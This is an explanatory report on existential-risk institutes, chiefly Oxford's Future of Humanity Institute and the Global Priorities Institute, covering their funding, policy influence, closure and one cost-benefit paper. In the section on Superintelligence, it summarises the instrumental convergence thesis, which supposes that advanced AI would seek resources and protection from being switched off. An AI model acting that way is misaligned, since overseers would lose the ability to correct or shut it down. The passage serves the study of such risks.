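# Academic and non-academic existential risk institutes: who does what, and how funders can choose between them

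## What existential risk institutes do and how they differ

Existential risk institutes study threats to humanity's survival, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and look for ways to reduce them. Some are university centres, with professors and students who publish journal articles. Others are independent nonprofits that write reports, brief ministers, advise companies or campaign. Both kinds depend heavily on philanthropists, who have to decide how much to give to each. The choice is hard because a philosophy paper may take decades to change anything, while a meeting with a senator may take a week, and nobody can observe a catastrophe that either may have prevented.

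### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 in *Existential Risks*, applying it to any risk that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition covers futures in which people survive, such as one where civilisation collapses and never recovers, or one where a worldwide dictatorship never ends. This half is harder to apply, because judging whether potential has been lost requires a view about what the future ought to hold. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023), a working paper from an Oxford institute, surveys ways of making the idea precise. One could define the catastrophe by the potential that humanity loses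 or by the drop in the future's expected value, and judge it by what actually follows or by what was likely at the time.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. Existential risks are therefore a subset of global catastrophic risks. There is no agreed threshold for how great the harm must be. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, collects three: 10 million deaths (or 10 trillion dollars of losses), a tenth of the world's population, and a quarter of it. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people, or as many as 20 million on the upper estimates, so it may meet the lowest threshold. A tenth of the world's population today would be about 800 million people. The 1918 influenza fell short of a tenth even on the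 highest estimate of 100 million deaths, which was 5.4% of the people then alive.

Since December 2022, Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) has defined existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Congress left out the loss of humanity's future potential, presumably because an emergency agency can plan for mass death more easily than for a future in which people survive but achieve less than they could have.

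### How the institutes arose

People were campaigning on these threats before there was a theory of existential risk. From the 1940s, physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb, or who feared it, warned the public and lobbied governments. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) credits the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, with groundwork for the 1963 test ban, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

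Institutes that treated all such threats as a single subject began to appear in the 2000s. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. Two independent institutes followed, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) reports that the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. According to Sundaram and Mani, the field grew up alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Philosophers dominated the field at first. Later researchers brought in methods from disaster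 studies and the study of complex systems, and examined how one failure sets off the next.

*Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), an article from the Cambridge centre, describes the field as a community, a science and "a project pursuing change". Most of these institutes are trying to be both a science and a project for change, which are judged by different standards, and this is much of why the institutes are difficult to compare.

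### Where an institute sits and what it produces

An institute's host and the kind of work it does are separate matters, although people often use "academic" to mean theoretical and "independent" to mean practical. The host determines who employs the staff, who signs the contracts and whose rules apply to hiring and money. The work may be background theory (concepts, arguments and models about which risks matter and why), direct policy work (briefing, advising or lobbying decision-makers, or drafting for them), or both. The following classification covers nine organisations and one joint project.

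| Organisation | Host | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), 2005–2024 | University of Oxford | Background theory |
| Global Priorities Institute (GPI) | University of Oxford | Background theory, in philosophy and economics |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | University of Cambridge | Both |
| Forethought | Independent | Background theory, mostly outside journals |
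| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Independent | Background theory on AI for two decades, now campaigning |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Independent since it left Oxford in 2021 | Both |
| METR, which tests what AI models can do | Independent | Both: measurement research and advice to AI companies |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | Independent | Direct policy work with the British government |
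| ControlAI | Independent | Direct policy work: lobbying legislators |
| The warning on mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) | Scientists from universities and independent bodies | Both |

Forethought does mainly theoretical research outside a university, as MIRI did in its early years. CSER, by contrast, is a university centre that does a good deal of what an outsider would call policy work. Physics Today reports that its researchers have embedded in government agencies to pass on findings about arms control and online regulation, and have joined role-playing exercises with military leaders to show them how easily their decisions can raise the risk of conflict. CSER's director found it "eye-opening" how readily the officers agreed to buy more kinds of weapons. The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory teaches an undergraduate class called "Are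 we doomed?", but it also organised a conference linked to a declaration by Nobel laureates on preventing nuclear war, which is close to campaigning.

METR fits the scheme least well because measuring an AI model's abilities is neither theory nor advice, though it informs both. None of the university groups in the table does mainly direct policy work, but such groups can exist. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for example, writes largely for officials in Washington.

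Directories of the field usually group institutes only by host. Sundaram and Mani list four university institutes devoted mainly to these risks (one of them, FHI, now closed), fourteen other university bodies that treat them as one focus among several, and fifteen independent institutes and think tanks, followed by specialist groups and networks. Funders can't tell from these headings which of the thirty-three ever speak to government ministers.

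### From idea to effect

An idea about a catastrophe lowers the risk only after several people have done different kinds of work on it. Someone has to name the problem, and someone has to show that it can be studied, with a model or evidence that others can check. Others then have to turn the findings into options that a government or company could adopt, a person with authority has to choose one, and staff have to carry it out.

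Nuclear winter is the best-known case of an idea that got most of the way from scientific concern to policy. In the early 1980s some scientists began to worry that the firestorms of a nuclear war would push soot into the stratosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. The atmospheric scientist Richard Turco named the effect, and Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled it in the journal *Science* in 1983. The idea seemed more plausible because of a 1980 hypothesis that dust from an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs in much the same way. The superpowers already had arms talks, though stalled ones, so nobody had to invent policy options. Sagan did the persuading himself, through a cover story in a Sunday magazine, then a conference and a book with the biologist Paul Ehrlich. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that took 2,692 missiles out of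 service.

Beard and colleagues think this may be when scientific concern about existential risk most directly influenced global policy. Their best evidence is the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's remark to Ronald Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been "a major influence". But a statesman's courtesy is weak evidence that Sagan changed policy, and the Cold War was ending for many other reasons. The episode also shows that the steps need not come in order. Sagan went to the press before the paper was published, which angered other scientists, and critics considered the model primitive even at the time.

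Universities should be good at the early steps. Peer reviewers check an argument before it is published, which matters when the subject sounds like science fiction. A famous university's name also gets unusual concerns a hearing, and scholars with secure posts can spend years on questions that officials have not yet considered. Universities also persuade people slowly, through teaching. In 2025, CSER admitted the first class of its one-year master's degree, about 30 students from 14 countries. Physics Today reported that they were heading for the civil service, finance and think tanks.

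Independent organisations should be better than academic institutes at drafting policy options and persuading officials, because they can hire quickly, respond to a bill the week it appears, and keep staff whose job is to know which official can sign off on a proposal. They are also somewhat freer to lobby, but American tax law limits lobbying by universities and other charities alike, and only nonprofits that forgo tax-deductible donations can lobby without a cap. Cautious administrators and promotion committees that count articles but not meetings probably hold academics back more than the law does. Neither kind of institute carries out policy decisions, though either can lend staff to the agency responsible.

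Academic and non-academic institutes often work on the same project. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) is a briefing note for the UN's disaster-reduction office, written by people from that office, the International Science Council, University College London, CSER and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, an independent group in Switzerland. A literature review by Sundaram and Mani, both of CSER, was meant to inform the note, but its public version is dated May 2025, two years after the note. The UN had the benefit of the scholarship in time only because scholars helped write the note.

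The American statute involved a longer series of contributors. Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, while working as an academic philosopher. Twenty years later, *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, an independent policy group, urged support for a bill by Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters on preparing for global catastrophes. Congress passed a law on the subject that December. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency must coordinate an assessment with more than a dozen other departments and agencies, and report to Congress within a year and then every ten years. A research centre that RAND runs for the department published an assessment in 2024, after the first deadline. Bostrom's paper was probably necessary for the law's wording,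 but the federation's article cannot show whether its advocacy changed any votes.

### What the published research looks like

Academic work on existential risk can at least be counted by its publications. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic bibliometric review of the field, a statistical study of its publications. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and found 3,437 documents with "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" in the title, abstract or, where available, full text.

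Many of the documents were irrelevant, because people also write about existential risk to an industry or a patient. The team sorted them using bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite the same works. A shared reference counted for less if many other documents in the set also cited it, so that a few famous papers would not link everything together. Software then grouped the documents into clusters. The team removed documents that shared at most one reference with the rest, along with clusters of five or fewer documents. They then read titles and abstracts and dropped whole clusters that most of the team judged off-topic. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters, about a third of the original set.

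Output rose from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, with a dip in 2020 that Jehn and colleagues tentatively attribute to researchers turning to Covid-19. AI was the largest topic, closely followed by climate change. The other clusters were foundational texts, governance, pandemics, transhumanism (the use of technology to overcome human limits), food security after a catastrophe, risk management, reasoning about risk, and biotechnology. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, which is strange because it is the field's oldest worry. Perhaps nuclear scholars use other words. The review covers only people who use two particular phrases, a narrower group than everyone who works on the dangers.

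Authors in the United States and Britain wrote about 60% of the publications, and few came from outside rich countries. About three quarters of the authors were men, including all ten of the most prolific. Sundaram and Mani found much the same concentration with a cruder search of the Scopus database. They write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, although their appendix lists dedicated centres in Kyoto and Beijing.

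For anyone comparing academic with independent institutes, the most useful result concerns employers. Many of the most prolific authors work, or worked, at just four places: CSER, FHI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people if the sky darkens or the power grid fails. Two of the four are university institutes and two are independent. So a nonprofit outside any university can publish in journals as steadily as one inside. (The lead author works at the Alliance and three others at CSER, so this is partly a field's portrait of itself, but a count of papers leaves little room for flattery.)

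The field's most influential works also owe little to prestigious journals. Jehn and colleagues rank three works highest by citations and the catalogue's relevance score: Bostrom's 2002 paper, the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, and *The Precipice* by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of AI, has more citations than any of them. Three of the four are books, and the paper appeared in the small *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. If Oxford helped these ideas, it did so more through salaries, time and a respected name than through journal peer review.

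The count also misses a great deal. OpenAlex records mainly university affiliations and does not break them down into institutes, so FHI and the Alliance do not appear by name in an automatic ranking of institutions. More seriously, Sundaram and Mani warn that much of the field's output is in reports, online forums and informally circulated documents that standard searches will not find. *A summary of current work in AI governance* adds that much strategy research in that area is never published. The gap is worst for direct policy work, where the product may be a private briefing or an amendment credited to someone else. CLTR and ControlAI would score close to zero on this measure, regardless of what they had achieved.

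## The Future of Humanity Institute: theory inside a university, 2005–2024

Oxford opened FHI in 2005 as a three-year project and closed it in 2024. At its largest, just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. They belonged to the philosophy faculty, though most were not philosophers. By then governments, AI companies and philanthropists had adopted much of FHI's vocabulary for threats to humanity's survival. By the end, FHI had to negotiate every hire.

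Two people have written FHI's history at length. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* is an insider's account by Anders Sandberg (2024), who worked there as a researcher from 2006 until it closed. For *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough interviewed former staff and also reported criticism of them. His magazine takes money from Open Philanthropy, which was FHI's biggest donor. The head of the philosophy faculty declined to speak to Ough, and Oxford sent only a short statement, so both histories rest mainly on what FHI's own people remember.

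### Early papers and the hunt for grants

The institute's first money came from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur and futurist who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, the largest gift it had ever received. Nick Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in the philosophy faculty, argued to the university's development office that some of it should be spent on humanity's long-term prospects. He got enough to pay a few people for three years.

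Besides Bostrom, FHI had three salaried researchers, and they needed more grants to keep going. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer subjects that have prestige, a track record and a clear target, and that belong to a discipline. FHI's subject met none of these criteria. The institute's first major project was therefore a study for the European Union, from 2006 to 2008, on the ethics of human enhancement. The Oxford team covered ways of improving people's thinking. The researchers delivered what the grant required and tried to protect some time for the questions they cared about more.

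Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg concedes that a fair number of these may have been written more to satisfy grants than to advance FHI's mission. He quotes an appeal to donors in which the writer explained that, without enough unrestricted money, "we have to chase academic funding pots" and do some less relevant work. The writer worried that private donors would then see that work and decide not to give. Academic norms also affected hiring, because faculty members from outside FHI sat on the appointment panels and expected candidates to have a record they could recognise.

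The distortion may have been smaller than this suggests. Bostrom and Sandberg had both belonged to an online group of human enhancement enthusiasts in the 1990s, so the European project fit interests they already had. FHI began winding down that work around 2010, well before it had much private money, because its researchers had come to think AI and catastrophic risks mattered more.

### Who paid, and on what terms

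Sandberg says 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School (created by Martin's gift), 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. These shares seem to leave out research grants, because the sums he lists from those three sources total about £4.4 million and split in roughly those proportions without counting money from the European Research Council or the Future of Life Institute.

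| Funder | Period | Amount | Purpose or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | Starting grant and extensions |
| Oxford Martin School | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | Programme on the impacts of future technology |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | Research on risk in insurers' models |
| Individual donors | Before 2016 | About £1m | Various |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8m | Grants to FHI researchers |
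| European Research Council | By 2017 | €2m | Decisions under deep uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m | General support, mostly for reserves |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13.4m over three years | AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy, partly conditional on hiring |

Funding gave the researchers more freedom when it came without a set topic. Amlin's money came from business but still tied staff to a topic that Sandberg calls "not a natural fit". Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) put FHI's budget at about £1 million a year, most of it from academic grants that were "lumpy and hard to predict". Of the £1.6 million grant, £1 million went into reserves, raising them from £327,000 to £1.327 million. FHI could then offer someone a job before knowing whether a grant application had succeeded, and keep people on when one grant ended before the next began.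 FHI told supporters that the gift would make it less dependent on large academic grants.

Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, had doubts as well. A substantial part of FHI's best work seemed to be Bostrom's own, and other funders already paid for that. Bostrom gave junior researchers little guidance. Extra money might therefore increase results much less than proportionally. FHI also had little experience with policy analysis or advocacy, and limited technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology.

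Sixteen months later Open Philanthropy offered up to eight times as much. Its *Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) sets out awards for AI governance, biosecurity and a training scheme for young researchers. Sandberg calls the foundation's support unrestricted, but this second award was tied to specific programmes, though ones FHI wanted. According to the University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*, £6 million came up front and the rest depended on hiring. The award was the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history.

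The money paid for two-year posts in the new Research Scholars Programme and, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), for up to eight graduate students. But much of it went unspent. Sandberg doesn't say how much, but he blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new appointments, and then its hiring freezes. Later payments depended on recruitment, so a freeze would presumably have delayed those too.

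Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, FHI's most cited work, in the institute's earlier years, when its budget was smaller. This timing counts against the assumption that larger grants lead to bigger ideas.

### From existential risk to government documents

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk predates FHI, although Sandberg lists the concept among those "originally invented at FHI". The institute can claim the work that followed: the 2008 conference and book on global catastrophic risks, Bostrom's 2013 paper on why preventing existential risk should be a global priority, and a good deal of argument about how large the risks are.

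In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used evidence from the deep past to put an upper limit on the natural rate of human extinction. Humans have been around for some 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards had a 1% chance of killing everyone in any given century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries in a row would be about one in 500 million (0.99 multiplied by itself 2,000 times). So the natural risk is almost certainly far below 1% a century, and if the present century is more dangerous than that, the reason must lie in human inventions. However, nobody can look back on a history in which humanity died out, so our survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. FHI researchers had worked on this bias for years, and the three authors drew on that work.

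Ord's book *The Precipice* brought this body of thought to general readers in March 2020, two weeks before Britain's first lockdown. Sandberg writes that it went on to influence policy in Britain and at the UN. Some of the links are easy to check. Ord wrote a piece on existential risks for the UN's 2020 *Human Development Report*, and he and Beckstead wrote a chapter on the subject for the 2014 annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. In both cases, the theory reached an official document because a theorist wrote part of it. The British chapter predates *The Precipice*, so the book cannot have brought the theory into that report.

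The book got a mention at the UN General Assembly in September 2021, in a speech by the British prime minister, Boris Johnson. In *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, Johnson (2021) said that an average mammal species lasts about a million years and that humanity, after 200,000 years, is like a sixteen-year-old who knows roughly how to drive. Sandberg and Ough both report that the speech quoted Ord. But UN News (2021) covered it as an appeal for action on climate change ahead of the Glasgow conference that Johnson was about to host, so Ord's work helped him argue for something his government was already doing.

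Other links depend on Sandberg's account. He writes that Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations, and that a minister gave a speech praising *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on British resilience that FHI staff co-wrote. The UN advice may have mattered more than the speech, because the Secretary-General's office puts proposals to governments, but Sandberg does not identify anything in those proposals that Ord changed. The record shows that FHI's ideas reached ministers and UN officials, but so far it is only weak evidence that any government reduced a risk as a result.

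### From *Superintelligence* to AI safety research

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk. The chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. It builds on two claims that FHI researchers had already defended in papers. The orthogonality thesis is that a system can be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, so there is no reason to expect an intelligent machine to be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off, because those help with nearly any goal. If both are right, dangerous behaviour is likely unless designers find a way to prevent it.

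FHI had been building an audience for the book before publication. It circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke. It hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on the technical side of AI safety, meaning how to keep advanced systems under control. The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly. Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI, wrote that it was "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI.

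Ough describes a donation by Musk as the first major funding for work on AI safety, and FHI researchers won $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015. Several people who spent time at FHI also did important technical work. Jan Leike later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. AI companies use it in every major language model. Owain Evans and two FHI research scholars helped build a test of whether models give truthful answers.

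Anyone can check the praise, the grants and the careers, but the claim that the book caused the field's growth is an inference. It is more plausible than the claim about *The Precipice* and government policy, because some of the most powerful people in the industry said at the time that the book had impressed them. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant page is weaker evidence of the book's effect than it first appears. It records only Beckstead's "impression" that the book had raised awareness of the risks, and Beckstead had co-written reports with FHI staff in 2014.

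Machine learning advanced faster in the 2010s than most specialists had expected, which would have drawn people and money to AI safety even without FHI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked outside academia, had also been warning about advanced AI for years, and spoke at FHI's 2008 conference. Sandberg acknowledges that for many of the institute's topics its outside associates did "the lion's share of field building". It would be too strong to credit FHI with the whole field, but I think the book probably brought forward the first large donations, and that an Oxford professor could get people to listen to the argument when Yudkowsky could not.

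### Insurers, Parliament and the pandemic

FHI worked mainly on theory, but it also worked directly with companies and officials. Its project with Amlin grew out of concern about insurers' worldwide reliance on the same few computer models to estimate losses from hurricanes, earthquakes and other disasters. If a popular model is wrong, many companies will make the same mistake at the same time, much as banks did before the crash of 2008. The researchers studied how errors get into such models and why people fail to catch them, and in 2015 the project produced a scoring system for this kind of shared risk. Sandberg believes it was the first industry collaboration in the history of Oxford's philosophy department. FHI later passed the work to another Oxford institute.

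Eight people from FHI, including Bostrom and Ord, accepted invitations to present to the British Parliament. Bostrom briefed a UN committee in 2015, and the biosecurity team attended meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva. Several junior researchers went on secondment to government to advise on technology policy. This shows that officials wanted to hear from FHI, but Sandberg's list of invitations does not record what they did with the advice.

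The pandemic gave FHI its clearest chance to be useful at short notice. Its biosecurity team noticed the outbreak early and told colleagues to prepare to work from home. Researchers then set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project, which wrote analyses for officials in several governments and, by Sandberg's account, reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led the forecasting, wanted to extend it worldwide and warn countries about a possible second wave. A philanthropist offered to pay, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit meant to spend it on outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) quotes Kulveit's worry that there was "some mismatch between the timescale of the crisis" and the time universities take to process grants.

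### What Oxford's administration cost

FHI's administrators jokingly measured work in a unit called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It took that many to get one small grant into FHI's account within the philosophy faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. At five minutes an email, this comes to more than three working days. An institute can manage that once, but it is harder when every appointment, contract and conference needs something similar. One former member told Ough that FHI had lost a new recruit because of the faculty's slowness.

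The rules also limited whom FHI could employ. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy, which was a serious handicap for an institute working on AI and pandemics. FHI also had to follow university pay scales, however much money donors gave. To get round some of these rules, Open Philanthropy paid $400,000 towards FHI's administration through an outside charity. FHI's AI governance team, by then its largest, left Oxford in 2021.

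In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds. It relaxed the hiring freeze occasionally, after negotiation, but fixed-term contracts kept running out, and by June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, a move that staff say was poorly received. Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

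The loss of staff matters far more to a donor than the emails. FHI had millions of pounds that it could not use for research, so a bigger grant would not have helped.

### Competing explanations for the closure

Sandberg describes the last years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". In a statement to Ough, Oxford praised FHI's contribution to an emerging field but explained the closure only by saying that it had considered the best structures for its research, as it regularly does, and decided to close the institute. A spokesperson told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the decision had been difficult. According to Bostrom, the university said privately that it lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI.

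In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he had used a racial slur and written that black people were less intelligent than white people. The philosopher Émile Torres, who had found the email, and other critics took it as evidence that longtermism has roots in eugenics. Oxford suspended Bostrom, investigated, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere. Cherwell's article on the closure also mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and backer of effective altruism whose business had collapsed in fraud a few months before the email was published. Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity* called the ideas associated with FHI "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies".

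The freeze began more than a year before either scandal, so neither can have started the decline, though they may have made a rescue harder. Bostrom says the university told him that the email played no part in its decision, and the university has not contradicted him.

FHI's own conduct is a better candidate. Sandberg admits that "we did not invest enough in university politics" and that staff several times misjudged how the rest of the university would take their messages. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once managed FHI, has written that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences were small, such as travelling without a risk assessment or forgetting to cancel a visitor's SIM card and leaving the faculty with the bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and had put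 his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thinks it set FHI back by about a year.

The two sides quarrelled partly because they valued different things. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI was also larger than the faculty that hosted it, and full of people from other disciplines. The Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same faculty and published more conventional work, outlived FHI. This suggests that an institute could survive under the faculty's rules if it was willing to look like a normal part of a philosophy department.

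Senior staff discussed bringing in a chief executive, moving to a college or to the physics faculty, and leaving Oxford, but they were reluctant to give up the university's name. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

### Where the researchers went

Bostrom published *Deep Utopia*, a book about what people would do with themselves if advanced AI went well. He told Ough that it might be his last, since books take years to write and he expects AI to match human abilities soon. Ord stayed in Oxford to work on AI governance at the Martin School, which had provided FHI's initial funding. Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research and has been finishing a very long book on the physical limits of what civilisations can achieve. Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI, and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology,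 continues to write about AI strategy.

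## The Global Priorities Institute and Forethought: theory with and without academic journals

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), FHI's neighbour in Oxford's philosophy faculty, opened in 2018 and closed in 2025. Its researchers studied many of the same questions as FHI but wrote mainly for philosophy and economics journals. William MacAskill, one of its founders, has since left the university for Forethought, an independent nonprofit in Oxford that publishes theory on its own website, without referees. The two are similar enough that comparing them gives some idea of what journals add, although the comparison is imperfect because Forethought concentrates on AI and GPI did not.

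### Winning over other academics

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) studied what people should do if they want to do as much good as possible and count everyone's good equally. It wanted to answer parts of that question itself and to get other academics working on the rest. While it was open, it gave priority to projects unlikely to come from "the normal run of academic research". Its staff were therefore in the odd position of seeking out such projects and then having to persuade academic referees to accept the results.

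Journals were central to the plan because academics need publications to get jobs. A graduate student who writes about human extinction may struggle to find a job if no respected journal publishes on it. Once *Ethics* and *Noûs* have published several papers on the topic, a supervisor can agree to it and referees have some idea how to judge new work. Other universities would then pay for most of the research.

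The Global Priorities Institute started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and £2 million pledged by two private philanthropists, according to its entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. After a round of support in February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended about £2.4 million more for running costs.

The philosophers did very well by GPI's own standard. Its final publication list includes ten papers with a staff author in four of philosophy's most respected journals: five in *Noûs*, two each in *Ethics* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and one in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. Staff also wrote or edited five books, and GPI hosted 20 workshops.

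In economics, by contrast, GPI's own staff wrote none of the four papers on the list from the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica* and the *Journal of Political Economy*. Affiliates at other universities wrote three, and an outside contributor wrote the fourth. GPI had partly intended this. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Eva Vivalt proposed a loose network of economists elsewhere, along with more empirical work. She had once compared studies of bed nets, deworming drugs and cash transfers in the hope of finding the best programme, and found that the results varied a great deal. If effects are that hard to predict in a well-studied area, they must be harder to predict where there is less evidence. GPI economists later ran experiments on how officials weigh evidence.

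GPI also employed predoctoral fellows, who do research for a year or two before starting a doctorate in economics. It lists 14 placements, at universities including Stanford, MIT, Chicago and the London School of Economics. The placements show that GPI picked able people, but not that they went on working on its questions. Philosophers with no post at GPI also published on its subjects, which is better evidence that its work influenced other researchers. One of them, Richard Pettigrew, asked in *The Monist* whether longtermists should want to hasten extinction rather than delay it.

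GPI closed at the end of July 2025 without giving a reason in its closing notice. It closed only fifteen months after FHI, so its more conventional publishing helped it last only a little longer, if at all. Money, departing staff or the faculty's own limits could each explain the closure, and without a published account there is no good way to tell which did.

### What a government should pay to prevent catastrophe

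In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Thornley, a GPI philosopher, ask what governments should spend even if future generations do not matter at all. They ask this because voters would throw out any government that fully acted on the longtermist argument. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, then governments should impose huge sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They might, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies.

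They use cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules. It starts from what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower that risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a "statistical life" is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and its lowest was about $7 million.

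Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than other researchers use. They propose a ten-year programme costing less than $400 billion. Of the $320 billion they itemise, about $300 billion is for pandemics and would pay for protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network to detect new pathogens in rivers and sewage. Nuclear risk and AI would get up to $10 billion each.

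Suppose the programme lowers the chance of such a catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion would kill at least five in every nine, and each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people that is 181,500 lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Suppose also that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. Less cautious assumptions give much larger benefits.

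| Fall in risk | Value of a statistical life | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit divided by $400bn cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $7m | 7% | $646bn | 1.6 |
| 0.5 points | $7m | 7% | $3.2tn | 8 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8m | 3% | $8.05tn | 20 |

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is the better estimate, and describe the second ratio only as "over 5".

The fall in risk is the weak point, because nobody can measure it. They defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a vast set of worlds that fit our evidence, and judging that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On the cautious values, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 points. They use Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a combined risk of 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade, so breaking even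 means removing roughly a thirtieth of the risk over a decade. Someone who thinks Ord's figures are a hundred times too high should reject the calculation, because the total risk over the decade would then be less than 0.06 points.

A footnote contains a stronger argument, which a finance ministry could accept without believing any forecast about extinction. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which makes the risk 1% a year. Lowering it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

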